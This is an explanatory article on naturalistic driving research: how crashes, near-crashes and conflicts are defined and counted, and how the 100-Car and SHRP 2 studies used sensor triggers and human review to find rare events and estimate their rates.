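# Naturalistic driving data: how often dangerous events happen on public roads, and how uneventful driving is removed from vehicle tests

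## Crashes, near-crashes and conflicts: the terms and the early counts (to 2000)

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of everyday driving on public roads, made without instructing the drivers. Some come from cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, others from roadside cameras, drones or the sensors of automated vehicles. Researchers use them to estimate how often crashes and other dangerous events happen, and engineers use them to build realistic traffic for testing automated vehicles. Nearly all the recorded driving is uneventful, so much of the work in this field is finding the few seconds that contain dangerous events and removing the rest without distorting the estimated rates of those events.

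Serious crashes are very rare per mile. In the United States, an estimated 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. That is one death per 91 million miles, a distance that a car driven 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover.

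Milder events are far more common. Svensson's (1998) doctoral thesis at Lund University, *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective*, reproduces estimates from US and Finnish data for an average driver who covers 20,000 km a year. The last column of the table converts them to rates per million miles.

| Event | One per | At 20,000 km a year | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
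| Risky situation | 120 km | 2 hours of driving | 13,400 |
| Near-accident | 2,000 km | 1 month | 800 |
| Accident | 150,000 km | 7.5 years | 11 |
| Injury accident | 2,000,000 km | 100 years | 0.8 |
| Fatal accident | 40,000,000 km | 2,000 years | 0.04 |

These are round figures from 1991 or earlier, and the US fatal rate is now well below the rate in the last row. The spread between the rows is more useful, with about 20,000 near-accidents for each fatal accident. A single driver or test car will encounter almost none of the serious events, so researchers either count the milder ones or collect data over very large mileages.

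### What counts as an event

"Safety-critical event" is the umbrella term for crashes, near-crashes and lesser conflicts. Studies define these differently, so a rate means little without the definitions used. One influential set of definitions comes from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which ran the 100-Car study, the first large project to record ordinary drivers in their own cars. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) defines a crash as any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy. The object may be a vehicle, barrier, pedestrian or animal, and a tyre striking a kerb can also count.

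A near-crash is a situation in which someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, by steering, braking or accelerating close to the limits of the vehicle. *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, by Neale, Dingus and colleagues, adds a milder class, the incident, which calls for a gentler evasive manoeuvre. Reviewers had no fixed threshold for separating the two classes, so they used their judgement, helped by measurements of the car's motion and its distance from other vehicles.

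"Conflict" is an older term. At a workshop in Oslo in 1977, researchers from many countries agreed on a general definition, which Svensson quotes, in which two or more road users approach each other to such an extent that "a collision is imminent if their movements remain unchanged". This definition requires a collision course between road users, so a lone car that skids towards a ditch can have a near-crash but not a conflict in the Oslo sense.

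Exposure is the amount of driving, in miles, hours or trips, over which someone counts events. A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. In *The 100 Car Naturalistic Driving Study*, Neale, Klauer and colleagues (2002) used a rate to estimate how many crashes their project would record. Earlier work had put US drivers at 556.15 police-reported crash involvements per 100 million vehicle miles. An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. The team hoped to record 2.88 million miles, which gives about 16 crashes (556.15 × 0.0288). Guo and colleagues also use "exposure" in the epidemiological sense, to mean the presence of a risk factor.

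### Measuring closeness in seconds

Two quantities turn "close" into a number. Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car behind another in the same lane:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

Suppose a car at 25 m/s is 20 m behind a car at 15 m/s. The gap is closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2 s. If nobody reacts, a second later the gap is 10 m and the TTC is 1 s. TTC is defined only when road users are on a collision course. Two cars travelling 3 m apart at the same speed have no TTC, although they could collide if the front car braked even briefly. Because TTC changes from moment to moment, analysts often keep the lowest value in an encounter. Swedish observers instead take the value when one road user starts to brake or swerve, and call it Time to Accident.

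Post-encroachment time (PET) is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a cyclist leaves the point where two paths cross at 4.0 s on a video clock and a car reaches it at 4.8 s, the PET is 0.8 s. PET can be measured even if the two were never on a collision course, so it can record close passes that have no time-to-collision (TTC). In the Dutch conflict technique, as Svensson describes it, a minimum TTC under 1.5 s signals potential danger in urban areas and a PET under 1 s is critical. Neither threshold accounts for speed, although a PET of 0.8 s is worse in front of a fast car than a slow one.

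### What police records contain and omit

Before researchers could film drivers, most knowledge of crashes came from the police. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*, the main US databases are a file of fatal crashes, started in 1975, and a nationally representative sample of police-reported crashes of all severities, started in 1988.

Crashes that nobody reports are missing from both. Telephone surveys for NHTSA put the unreported share at 47% in 1981 and about 30% in 2010, and most of these crashes damaged only property. The National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that 13.1 million crashes happened in 2024, including unreported ones, while NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes. By those figures, more than half went unreported.

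"The crash rate" therefore depends on what one counts. Deaths and the death rate for 2024 together imply about 3.3 trillion vehicle miles. Over that distance there were:

- 0.011 fatal crashes per million miles
- 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles
- 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles
- 4.0 crashes of any kind per million miles, on the NSC estimate

The last figure is twice the police-reported rate for the same drivers in the same year. The gap widens when cameras also record minor crashes. In the 100-Car study, only 12 of the 69 crashes that reviewers could fully code were reported to the police.

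Police statistics also heavily under-represent pedestrians and cyclists compared with hospital records, according to Svensson. The reports that do exist give little information about why a crash happened. Neale and colleagues describe a rear-end collision for which an officer writes "following too close". The form would look the same whether the driver was tired or distracted, or traffic had backed up around a blind corner.

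### Heinrich's triangle and the traffic conflict technique

The idea of estimating serious events from mild ones came from factories. H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, argued in the 1930s that for each major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. These counts form a triangle when drawn with the rare events at the top. Predicting serious events from the triangle requires assuming that the ratio between its layers is stable. Preventing them by removing the causes of mild events also requires assuming that mild and serious events share causes. The 100-Car planners cited Heinrich's work as some evidence, from other areas of safety, that near-crashes, errors and accidents are linked, and they listed a comparison with the triangle among their goals.

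Traffic engineers arrived at a similar scheme by watching junctions. *Traffic conflict characteristics* (Perkins and Harris, 1968) presented the first known traffic conflict technique. Perkins and Harris worked at General Motors, and their task was to see whether the company's cars fared differently from other makes at junctions. *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975), a review for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes the procedure. Two observers parked 100 to 300 feet from a junction for a ten-hour counting day. One counted conflicts and the other counted traffic, in 15-minute samples that alternated between two opposite approaches, which left two and a half hours of data for each approach. A conflict was either a traffic violation or an evasive action shown by brake lights or a forced lane change. The procedure sorted conflicts into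 five types, such as left-turn and rear-end, with more than 20 specific criteria.

Conflict counts were attractive because they were quick to collect. A junction might need years to accumulate enough accidents to judge its safety, but it produces conflicts within a day. FHWA worked with three state highway departments to test the assumption that more conflicts mean more accidents, using data from 886 junction approaches. The ratio of accidents to conflicts varied widely by conflict type. At four-way junctions with signals, there were 56 accidents per 100,000 cross-traffic conflicts but only 3 per 100,000 rear-end conflicts, so a plain total combines conflicts that correspond to very different numbers of accidents.

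Conflicts and accidents were less closely correlated than first reported. FHWA had found a correlation of 0.84 at 94 T-junctions without signals. Glennon and Thorson recalculated it from the raw data and got 0.59, which means that conflicts accounted for about 35% of the variation in accidents. Busy junctions have more of both, and with traffic volume held constant, the correlation fell to 0.35, or about 12% of the variation. In a Canadian study of 59 junctions, accidents correlated at 0.45 with conflicts and at 0.67 with traffic volume alone. When the researchers divided both accidents and conflicts by volume, the correlation between them disappeared (−0.08).

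That is strong evidence against the brake-light version, though accident counts were also a poor standard to test it against. In Washington State their year-to-year reliability was only 0.60 to 0.65, so even a good measure of danger could not have matched them closely.

One response was to count only severe conflicts. In Britain, B. R. Spicer graded conflicts from 1 (precautionary braking) to 5 (emergency action followed by a collision) and kept only grades 3 to 5. At six junctions, the number of these serious conflicts in ten hours correlated almost perfectly with the number of injury accidents in three years. Glennon and Thorson found the correlation unbelievable because the grading was subjective and the junctions were few and unusually complex.

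The Swedish researcher Christer Hydén and colleagues at Lund graded conflicts more rigorously, by Time to Accident and by the speed of the road user who took evasive action. They drew the result as a pyramid, with undisturbed passages at the bottom and accidents at the top. For each manoeuvre, they also estimated the number of serious conflicts per police-reported injury accident, which was about 8,000 for cars on crossing paths and about 36,000 for cars on more nearly parallel paths. If observers count 20 serious conflicts a day between cars on crossing paths, or 7,300 a year, the estimate is a little under one injury accident a year. In a trial in Malmö, trained observers' Time to Accident values were off by only 0.05 s on average, but the observers missed about a quarter of the conflicts they should have scored.

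Researchers disagreed about whether such events belong on one scale with accidents. Some held that a conflict by definition does not end in a collision, so conflicts occur in parallel with accidents and cannot lead to them. Svensson replies that a single conflict is no evidence of accident risk, but that many similar conflicts at one site show how often all but one of the conditions for an accident are present together. Hydén's data partly support Svensson's view, since accidents and serious conflicts overlapped widely in speed and Time to Accident.

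Svensson's own observations make the simple triangle harder to defend. At three junctions, encounters between drivers and pedestrians were most common in the middle of the severity scale, not at the mild end. At the junction without signals, drivers who went straight ahead had many encounters of fairly high severity but few of the highest. With signals, encounters were milder and more spread out in severity, which seemed to allow an occasional very dangerous one. Svensson suggests that frequent moderate scares keep road users alert. With three sites this is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a junction with fewer moderate conflicts can be the more dangerous one. The question [Can near-crashes stand in for crashes?] was still open when researchers began putting cameras in cars.

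Neither police files nor roadside counts recorded the seconds before an event. Police officers arrive after the crash, and Hydén could compare accidents with conflicts only from the moment someone began to brake or swerve. Roadside observers can see brake lights but not where the driver was looking. Both sources also lacked data on uneventful driving. Observers could count passing vehicles and calculate conflicts per 1,000 opportunities, but they did not know how the same drivers behaved between junctions. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether drowsiness, for example, is more common before a crash than in ordinary driving.

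By around 2000 several teams had put recording equipment into vehicles, each covering short distances and using its own criteria. Neale and colleagues compared the results for their 2002 plan and found rates from 178 near-crashes per million miles among long-haul truck drivers to 14,763 in a trial of a car navigation system. The trial covered 2,032 miles, so its rate is based on about 30 near-crashes. The truck study saved data only when a sensor reading passed a threshold, for example during hard braking. The 100-Car team chose to record continuously and look for events afterwards.

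## Cameras in volunteers' cars: the 100-Car study and SHRP 2 (2001–2016)

Between January 2003 and July 2004, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute recorded the everyday driving of 241 people in 100 cars around Washington, DC. NHTSA and the Virginia Department of Transportation sponsored the project, known as the 100-Car study, which began in 2001. Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) reported about 2 million miles of driving and almost 43,000 hours of data in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II*, with video from five cameras in every car. The project also prepared for a larger study, in which the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), funded by the US government, used much the same method in more than 3,000 cars from 2010 to 2013.

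In both studies, software searched the recordings for suspicious moments, and people then watched the video of them. The studies found almost the same crash rate, but their near-crash rates differed about fivefold. Most of that difference seems to come from how each team searched.

### The cars, the drivers and the equipment

Drivers in the 100-Car study received no instructions about how to drive, and no experimenter rode with them. The team told them the study was about traffic in northern Virginia. The researchers fitted equipment to 78 volunteers' own cars and paid them $125 a month, plus a bonus at the end. The other 22 volunteers had free use of a leased car. The team replaced people who moved away or repeatedly crashed leased cars, so the study had 109 main drivers. Relatives and friends who borrowed the cars brought the total number of drivers to 241.

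Dingus and colleagues wanted to record as many crashes as possible, so they looked for young drivers and long-distance commuters in a busy metropolitan area. They hoped that 60% of the main drivers would be under 25, but only 34% were. More than three-quarters of the volunteers said they drove over 15,000 miles a year, but only about 30% drove that far during the study.

A computer in the boot collected the data. The five cameras covered the road ahead, the road behind, the right side of the car, the driver's face with part of the left side, and the driver's hands and feet. Radar units sat behind plastic number plates at the front and rear, and other sensors measured acceleration, turning rate, position and distance from the lane markings. The computer also read speed and braking from the car's own network. A driver who noticed something unusual could press a button above the mirror and describe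 it aloud.

Staff in "chase vehicles" collected the recordings in person, which is one reason the study stayed in one region. They called each car by mobile phone to get its location, drove to it and copied the data through a socket near the rear number plate. The data came to 6.4 terabytes and filled 1,361 DVDs.

Cameras might make people drive more carefully than usual. Dingus and colleagues found that any such effect faded within the first hour of driving, and the recordings include severe drowsiness, aggressive driving and traffic violations. The study had no unrecorded drivers for comparison, so a small lasting effect remains possible. Whether the car was leased or private mattered more, with more events per mile in leased cars, even among the few people who drove both.

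### From raw recordings to a list of events

The team could not watch all 43,000 hours of video, so it used triggers to pick out moments for review. The trigger values below are in g, the acceleration of a falling object (about 9.8 m/s²). Braking at 0.6 g slows a car by about 13 mph every second.

| Signal | What set off the trigger in the 100-Car study |
|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 g or more |
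| Braking or accelerating | 0.6 g or more |
| Braking or accelerating close to a vehicle ahead | 0.5 g or more, with a time to collision (TTC) of 4 s or less |
| Milder braking close to a vehicle ahead | 0.4 to 0.5 g, with a TTC of 4 s or less and a gap of at most 100 feet |
| Vehicle approaching from behind | TTC of 2 s or less, a gap of at most 50 feet, and more than 0.3 g of acceleration or braking by the vehicle behind |
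| Swerving | A change of heading of at least 4 degrees and back again within 3 s |
| Button | The driver pressed it |

The team set these thresholds through what it called a sensitivity analysis. When about 10% of the expected recordings had arrived, the researchers set the triggers loosely enough to flag almost every event, along with a great deal of ordinary driving. Reviewers watched each flagged moment and marked it as valid if it contained something relevant to safety. The researchers then tightened the thresholds a little, counted the valid and invalid moments that remained, and repeated the process. They aimed to miss fewer than 10% of valid events while keeping false alarms below 30%.

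The team could not reach both targets. Many of the early estimates came from studies of long-haul truck drivers, and car drivers braked, accelerated and steered much more variably. The team chose to keep misses low and accept the false alarms. Reviewers watched more than 110,000 flagged moments and found 10,548 valid ones, so about nine flags in ten were false.

In this analysis, a miss is a valid event that the loosest setting flagged and a tighter setting did not. The true miss rate is unknown because even the loosest setting might not have flagged some events, such as another car passing dangerously close when the driver neither reacted nor pressed the button.

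The team trained the reviewers, mostly students, for about four hours and then supervised them. For each flagged moment, the reviewers watched 90 seconds of video, from one minute before the trigger to 30 seconds after it. They could accept or reject about 50 moments an hour, but coding a valid event in full took about 15 minutes. At those rates, sorting the flags would take about 2,200 hours and coding the valid events about 2,600 more.

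Reviewers used a decision tree to sort valid events into crashes, near-crashes and incidents. The guidelines suggested braking above 0.5 g, or steering that produced more than 0.4 g sideways, as signs of a near-crash. "Incidents" covered two milder kinds of event:

- **Crash-relevant conflicts:** someone made a gentler manoeuvre to avoid a crash, but one outside the driver's normal range of braking and steering.
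- **Proximity conflicts:** road users came extraordinarily close and nobody reacted, apparently because somebody was unaware of the danger.

Each driver had their own normal range, so a driver who habitually braked hard had to brake harder than a gentle braker for an event to count as a crash-relevant conflict. Reviewers also found 1,423 "non-conflicts", such as unsafe tailgating without immediate danger, which the event counts leave out.

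To see whether reviewers made the same judgements, the team gave them three tests of 20 events each and compared their answers with those of expert reviewers. The average agreement was 88%, though individual scores ranged from 65% to 100%. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

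The reviewers' kappa was 0.65, which corresponds to about 83% observed agreement if chance alone would produce 50%. These tests mainly measured agreement on whether a moment was valid, so they provide much less evidence of how consistently reviewers separated near-crashes from incidents. The managers reduced this problem by coding all the crashes and near-crashes themselves.

### Why software could not find near-crashes alone

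Human review is slow, and the planners of a future 5,000-car study did not expect to be able to store continuous video. Dingus and colleagues therefore tried to define a near-crash by sensor readings alone. They plotted the gap to the vehicle ahead against the closing speed and looked for a boundary that separated near-crashes from false alarms. No boundary worked well, because the car's movements in near-crashes were often almost identical to those in ordinary driving. For example, a driver who plans to change lanes may approach a slower car quickly without danger.

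Radar errors made the problem worse. The radar could lose the vehicle ahead during a lane change or pick up a guard rail on a bend. In one crash, a driver swerved to avoid the car in front and hit a telephone pole. The radar lost that car as the two vehicles grazed each other.

The researchers then combined several sensor readings and adjusted the trigger to each driver's habits. They estimated that a trigger of this kind for a larger study could reach the following accuracy:

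| | Trigger classifies it as invalid | Trigger classifies it as valid |
|---|---|---|
| **Invalid moment** | 79.8% (correct rejection) | 20.2% (false alarm) |
| **Valid event** | 28.1% (miss) | 71.9% (hit) |

These figures are for a proposed trigger, not the ones used to identify the 100-Car events. The proposed trigger would have missed more than a quarter of the valid events. Most of those were near-crashes, since crashes usually produce an obvious jolt.

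A false-alarm rate of 20% would also leave most of the selected moments invalid, because valid events are rare. If 1,000 candidate moments included 100 valid events, roughly the proportion that reviewers found in the 100-Car flags, the trigger would select 72 of the valid events and 182 of the 900 invalid moments. Only 28% of the selected moments would be valid, so people would still have to check the video. Dingus and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and SHRP 2 kept human review.

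### How many events, and over how many miles

The 100-Car study recorded 82 crashes, 15 of them known to the police, as well as 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. The table gives two sets of rates for these events. The first uses the headline figure of 2 million miles, and the second uses the smaller mileages that Dingus and colleagues used for their own rates of rear-end events: 1.84 million for crashes and 1.37 million for near-crashes and incidents.

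| Event | Count | Per million miles (2 million miles) | One event per | Per million miles (smaller mileages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 15 | 7.5 | 133,000 miles | 8.2 |
| Any crash | 82 | 41 | 24,000 miles | 45 |
| Near-crash | 761 | 380 | 2,600 miles | 555 |
| Incident | 8,295 | 4,150 | 240 miles | 6,050 |

The smaller mileages are probably more accurate. The equipment had 45 serious failures and 268 minor ones, and when a car's sensors failed, the triggers often had no data in which to find events, but the miles still counted as driven. The report's 47,383 hours of data and average speed of 29 mph also point to a smaller total, 1.37 million miles. The headline rates for near-crashes and incidents are therefore probably about a third too low.

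A later recount in *100-Car Reanalysis* (McClafferty and Hankey, 2010) supports this. Reviewers went through all 181,935 trip files to identify who was driving. They found 407 drivers, 166 more than the first count, but most of the extra drivers had driven very little. The main drivers covered 89% of the 1,256,578 miles in trips with an identified driver.

About 90 seconds are also missing from the start of each trip, because the computer had to start up after the driver turned the key. Over 181,935 trips, that comes to about 4,500 hours, equal to roughly a tenth of the recorded time. The car was probably slow or stationary for much of it, but drivers often begin a trip by reversing and manoeuvring in car parks, where minor collisions happen.

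Many analyses use 69 crashes instead of 82 because the other 13 happened while the computer was starting or lacked complete data for another reason, such as a failed camera. Sixteen crashes were rear-end collisions in which the recorded car struck the one ahead, but an analysis of what the vehicle ahead had been doing could use only 14.

Most of the crashes were minor. Of the 69 with complete data, reviewers assigned:

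- 5 to level I, with an injury or an airbag deployment and a police report
- 7 to level II, with property damage and a police report
- 21 to level III, with property damage but no police report
- 36 to level IV, a light contact or a tyre strike

Three-quarters of the single-vehicle crashes were in the lowest severity level. A driver who clips a kerb has lost some control of the car, but no crash database would contain the event.

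The police-reported rate of 7.5 per million miles is more than twice the 2024 national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. The study's rate is based on only 15 crashes, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 12. Even the low end is above the national rate, which is expected because the researchers chose young and urban drivers because they were likely to crash.

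Events were also spread unevenly among drivers. About two-thirds of the main drivers had no crash, and 7% had three or four. Nearly half had more than 50 incidents in a year, while 7.5% had none. One woman aged 35 to 44 drove 19,833 miles, about 1% of the miles driven in the study, and had 4 crashes, 56 near-crashes and 456 incidents. She accounted for 7% of the study's near-crashes.

This matters for the confidence intervals. Dingus and colleagues calculated them from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Its standard error is the square root of the count, so the 16 rear-end striking crashes become:

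(16 ± 1.96 × √16) ÷ 1.84 = 4.4 to 13.0 per million miles

The calculation assumes that one event does not make another more likely. When a few drivers produce many of the events, the uncertainty about drivers in general is greater than the intervals suggest, especially for near-crashes and incidents, whose intervals are very narrow.

Conflicts with a vehicle ahead included about 25 near-crashes and 440 incidents for every crash, close to the 29 and 300 in Heinrich's triangle. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the layers of the two triangles represent different things.

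Crashes and near-crashes also tended to happen in different situations. The vehicle ahead had stopped in all 14 crashes that reviewers could classify by its movement, but it was still moving and slowing down in 160 of the 293 near-crashes. This difference complicates estimating crash risk from near-crashes.

### SHRP 2: the same method with 3,000 cars

SHRP 2 collected data at six sites. Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo each supplied more than 20% of the data, Durham in North Carolina about 15%, and State College in Pennsylvania and Bloomington in Indiana the rest. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) gives a total of about 3,400 participants in 3,358 vehicles. Later summaries report more than 3,500 drivers and about 35 million miles of driving.

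Other countries ran similar, smaller studies. The European UDRIVE project recorded cars, trucks and powered two-wheelers in several countries, and the Australian Naturalistic Driving Study followed volunteers in New South Wales and Victoria. In China, Tongji University, General Motors and Virginia Tech recorded 60 drivers in Shanghai.

Each SHRP 2 car had four camera views instead of five, a forward radar, accelerometers and a connection to the car's network. Recording began about 30 seconds after the driver started the engine. The project collected 6.56 million files. The first large task was to identify the driver in each one, because only people who had signed a consent form could be in the study. Reviewers examined nearly 99% of the files and kept 5,512,900 trip files, about 85% of those examined. Most of the rest showed drivers who had probably not given consent.

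Hankey and colleagues then ran a dozen triggers on the remaining trips. The next table shows the number and share of each trigger's flags that reviewers confirmed as valid.

| Trigger | Crashes | Near-crashes | Milder conflicts | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 0.65 g or more | 626 | 3,950 | 4,680 | 22% |
| Driver's button | (2,062 in all) | | | 15% |
| Braking at 0.3 g or more on a freeway | 28 | 1,500 | 2,746 | 8% |
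| Anti-lock brakes activated | 456 | 1,462 | 2,549 | 4% |
| Rapid turn one way and then the other | 25 | 61 | 48 | 3% |
| Sideways acceleration of 0.75 g or more | 218 | 71 | 48 | 2% |
| Accelerating at 0.5 g or more | 241 | 41 | 25 | 2% |
| Sudden change in sideways acceleration | 384 | 56 | 42 | 1% |
| Traction control activated | 96 | 22 | 101 | 1% |
| Stability control activated | 17 | 6 | 39 | 1% |
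| Swerve | 32 | 17 | 28 | under 1% |
| Airbag deployed | 1 | 0 | 0 | under 1% |

Hard braking was by far the best trigger, but almost four in five of its flags were false. One event can set off several triggers, so the rows do not add up to the number of events. A long event may also set off the same trigger twice, since the software merged only flags that came within two seconds of each other. That may be one reason the hard-braking row contains more near-crashes than the 2,705 in the finished database.

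Triggers based on hard braking and anti-lock brakes found far more near-crashes than crashes, while those based on sideways movement found mostly crashes. This is probably because drivers who narrowly avoid a crash usually brake, whereas a tyre hitting a kerb jolts the car sideways. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes that a study finds therefore depends on which triggers it uses.

Reviewers also learned of events from sources other than triggers. Site staff reported crashes that participants had mentioned or damage that the staff noticed on a car, and other reviewers came across events while watching video for another purpose. The equipment could also send in a short piece of data when it detected a possible crash.

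More than 100 reviewers worked on the project, under stricter controls than in the 100-Car study. New reviewers had to score 90% on a test before they could code events, and a second person checked every crash and near-crash. In periodic tests, their coding of crashes and near-crashes matched the experts' 88% of the time, averaged over 75 items, many of them easy, such as whether an airbag deployed. Agreement was only 70% to 80% on the driver's evasive manoeuvre, which is central to deciding whether an event was a near-crash.

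SHRP 2 sorted crashes by their consequences and the force of the impact, without requiring a police report:

| Level | What it includes | Count | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Airbag deployment, injury, rollover, towing, or a very large change in speed or acceleration | 112 | 3.2 |
| II | At least about $1,500 of damage, or acceleration above 1.3 g | 159 | 4.5 |
| III | Contact with little or no damage, and most unplanned departures from the road | 633 | 18 |
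| IV | Low-risk tyre strike, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn | 637 | 18 |

The rates assume 35 million miles of driving. There were 1,549 crashes, or 44 per million miles, including a few rollovers that the public database leaves out. Hankey and colleagues judged that the 271 crashes in levels I and II were probably serious enough to report to the police, but they did not know how many drivers had reported them.

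### Baselines: recording what normal driving looks like

In the 100-Car study, reviewers found some form of inattention in 78% of the crashes and 65% of the near-crashes. Readers can infer little about risk from these percentages without a baseline showing how common inattention is in ordinary driving. Dingus and colleagues noted that this comparison was missing for mobile phones, and later work on the 100-Car data used baseline samples to make it.

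The comparison uses odds. Suppose drivers were using a phone in 12% of crashes and 6% of baselines. The odds of phone use are 0.12 ÷ 0.88 = 0.136 in crashes and 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.064 in ordinary driving. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.1, so phone use was associated with roughly twice the odds of a crash.

SHRP 2's planners considered two ways to choose baselines. In a case-crossover design, researchers match each crash with ordinary driving under similar conditions, such as time of day, weather and type of road. This removes some sources of bias, but researchers have to agree on what to match, and the sample cannot show how common a behaviour is in driving overall. In a case-cohort design, researchers take a random sample of all participants' driving. The planners chose the case-cohort design because it could answer more questions, though they accepted that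 it might produce more bias for a specific question.

The team sampled baselines in proportion to the time each participant spent driving faster than 5 mph, with at least one baseline for everyone. A participant with 0.1% of this time would contribute about 20 of the 20,000 baselines. Reviewers coded 37 of the 75 items for each baseline. The team had to start sampling before all the data arrived and rebalanced the sample afterwards, which left 12,586 additional baselines. Researchers can add these for greater statistical power, but the larger sample no longer represents drivers in proportion to their driving time.

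The 5 mph limit was meant to exclude long periods at a standstill, when a driver can hardly cause a crash. It also excludes almost all waiting at traffic lights, so the baselines omit drivers who look at a phone while stopped. The crash data still include cars struck from behind while stopped, so any comparison of the two has to allow for this mismatch.

### Near-crashes by driver age

Young drivers had near-crashes more often in both studies. In SHRP 2, teenagers had 81.6 near-crashes per million miles, young adults 56.6 and experienced adults 37.3, so the teenage rate was 2.2 times that of experienced adults. In the 100-Car study, drivers aged 18 to 20 had crashes and near-crashes involving inattention at up to four times the rate of some groups over 35.

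The SHRP 2 age figures are hard to reconcile with the overall count. Dividing 2,705 near-crashes by 35 million miles gives 77 per million miles, which is nearly the teenagers' rate, although most drivers were older. The age analysis must have used a narrower set of near-crashes or a different mileage, so the comparison between age groups is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

### Why the ratio of near-crashes to crashes changed

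The 100-Car study found about nine near-crashes for every crash, while in SHRP 2's early count there were fewer than two. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005), an early press release, had put the ratio at 15, which would fit a count of about 50 crashes. These differences suggest that the ratio is not a stable property of traffic, and they can be explained by looking at the underlying rates.

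| Event | 100-Car, per million miles | SHRP 2, per million miles | Near-crashes per crash, 100-Car | Near-crashes per crash, SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes | 380 | 77 | | |
| All crashes | 41 | 44 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Crashes without light contacts and low-risk tyre strikes | 17 | 26 | 23 | 3.0 |
| Crashes reported, or serious enough to report, to the police | 7.5 | 7.7 | 51 | 10 |

The two studies' crash rates are almost the same, both for all crashes and for serious ones. That may be partly chance, because the drivers, places and definitions all differed, and the 100-Car study had only 15 police-reported crashes. But the near-crash rates differ by a factor of five, or about seven using the smaller mileage figure for the 100-Car study.

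Both ratios are lower than people might expect, partly because the crash counts include the mildest crashes. Light contacts and tyre strikes made up just over half of the 100-Car crashes with complete data, and low-risk tyre strikes made up about 40% of SHRP 2 crashes. These crashes do not explain the difference between the studies, because removing them raises both ratios and widens the gap.

The studies' definitions explain part of the difference in their results. SHRP 2 counted an unplanned departure from the road as a crash even if the car hit nothing, which added to its level III crashes. Its written definition of a near-crash was, if anything, broader than the 100-Car definition, because it required a rapid evasive manoeuvre but not one that approached the limits of the vehicle. That should have produced more near-crashes, but SHRP 2 found far fewer.

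Driver age cannot explain the gap either. Even if the 100-Car drivers had all been teenagers and the SHRP 2 drivers all experienced adults, the SHRP 2 rates by age suggest that the 100-Car rate would be only about 2.2 times as high. Heavy traffic around Washington probably contributed to the higher 100-Car rate, but its effect cannot be measured from the sources.

The difference in how the two studies searched for events is a better explanation. The 100-Car triggers could flag braking at 0.4 g if radar showed a vehicle close ahead. SHRP 2's main trigger needed 0.65 g, and the search did not include the processed radar data. Braking at 0.5 g on a city street to avoid the car in front would have set off a 100-Car trigger, but SHRP 2 might have missed it unless the anti-lock brakes came on. SHRP 2 also had a more sensitive trigger, at 0.3 g, but only for freeways.

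SHRP 2's reviewers started with the flags that had the strongest sensor readings and worked down, because the main goal was to find crashes. This order works well for crashes, since more serious ones tend to produce a larger jolt, but less well for near-crashes, since a frightening one can leave a weak signal. Hankey and colleagues give the example of another vehicle almost hitting the side of the participant's car. If the participant does nothing to avoid it, the button may be the only way to find the event.

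For these reasons, Hankey and colleagues expected many more undetected near-crashes than undetected crashes, and they said the database would grow. Later releases did contain more near-crashes. The early count of 2,705 near-crashes is therefore a minimum, and any rate or ratio calculated from SHRP 2 should be reported with the version of the data used.

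## Can near-crashes stand in for crashes? (2006 onwards)

The 100-Car study recorded 69 crashes that reviewers could fully code. The driver was doing something as distracting as dialling a phone or reading in only five of them, too few to give a useful estimate of the risk from such distractions. In 2006 Dingus and colleagues proposed analysing crashes and near-crashes together, which would multiply the number of events by twelve.

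Near-crashes can stand in for crashes only if they are a good surrogate measure, meaning a frequent, milder event from which researchers can estimate the rate or risk of crashes. The evidence supports using near-crashes to help identify risk factors and hard braking to help rank dangerous roads. But no fixed ratio converts the number of near-crashes into the number of crashes, and near-crashes under-represent crashes in which nobody reacted.

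### Two conditions for a surrogate

In 2010 Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes:

- Near-crashes and crashes must have the same or similar causes.
- Their frequencies must be strongly associated under different circumstances.

They illustrated the need for similar causes with a factory where machines often injure workers' hands and objects falling from the roof occasionally kill someone. Making the machines safer would not prevent the deaths, so hand injuries are a poor surrogate for the deaths.

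Guo and colleagues compared how often certain factors, such as distraction or a wet road, were present in the 100-Car crashes and near-crashes. They could not test causes directly, because most crashes result from a combination of circumstances that is hard to reconstruct from counts. Crashes had an average of 2.04 factors and near-crashes 2.14. The only clear difference was in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where crashes had more factors (2.93 against 2.27). Every factor found in crashes also appeared in near-crashes.

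The drivers' reactions differed much more:

| Type of conflict | Driver reacted in crashes | Driver reacted in near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 45 of 68 (66%) | 723 of 760 (95%) |
| With a vehicle ahead | 5 of 14 (36%) | 377 of 377 (100%) |
| With a vehicle behind | 5 of 12 (42%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
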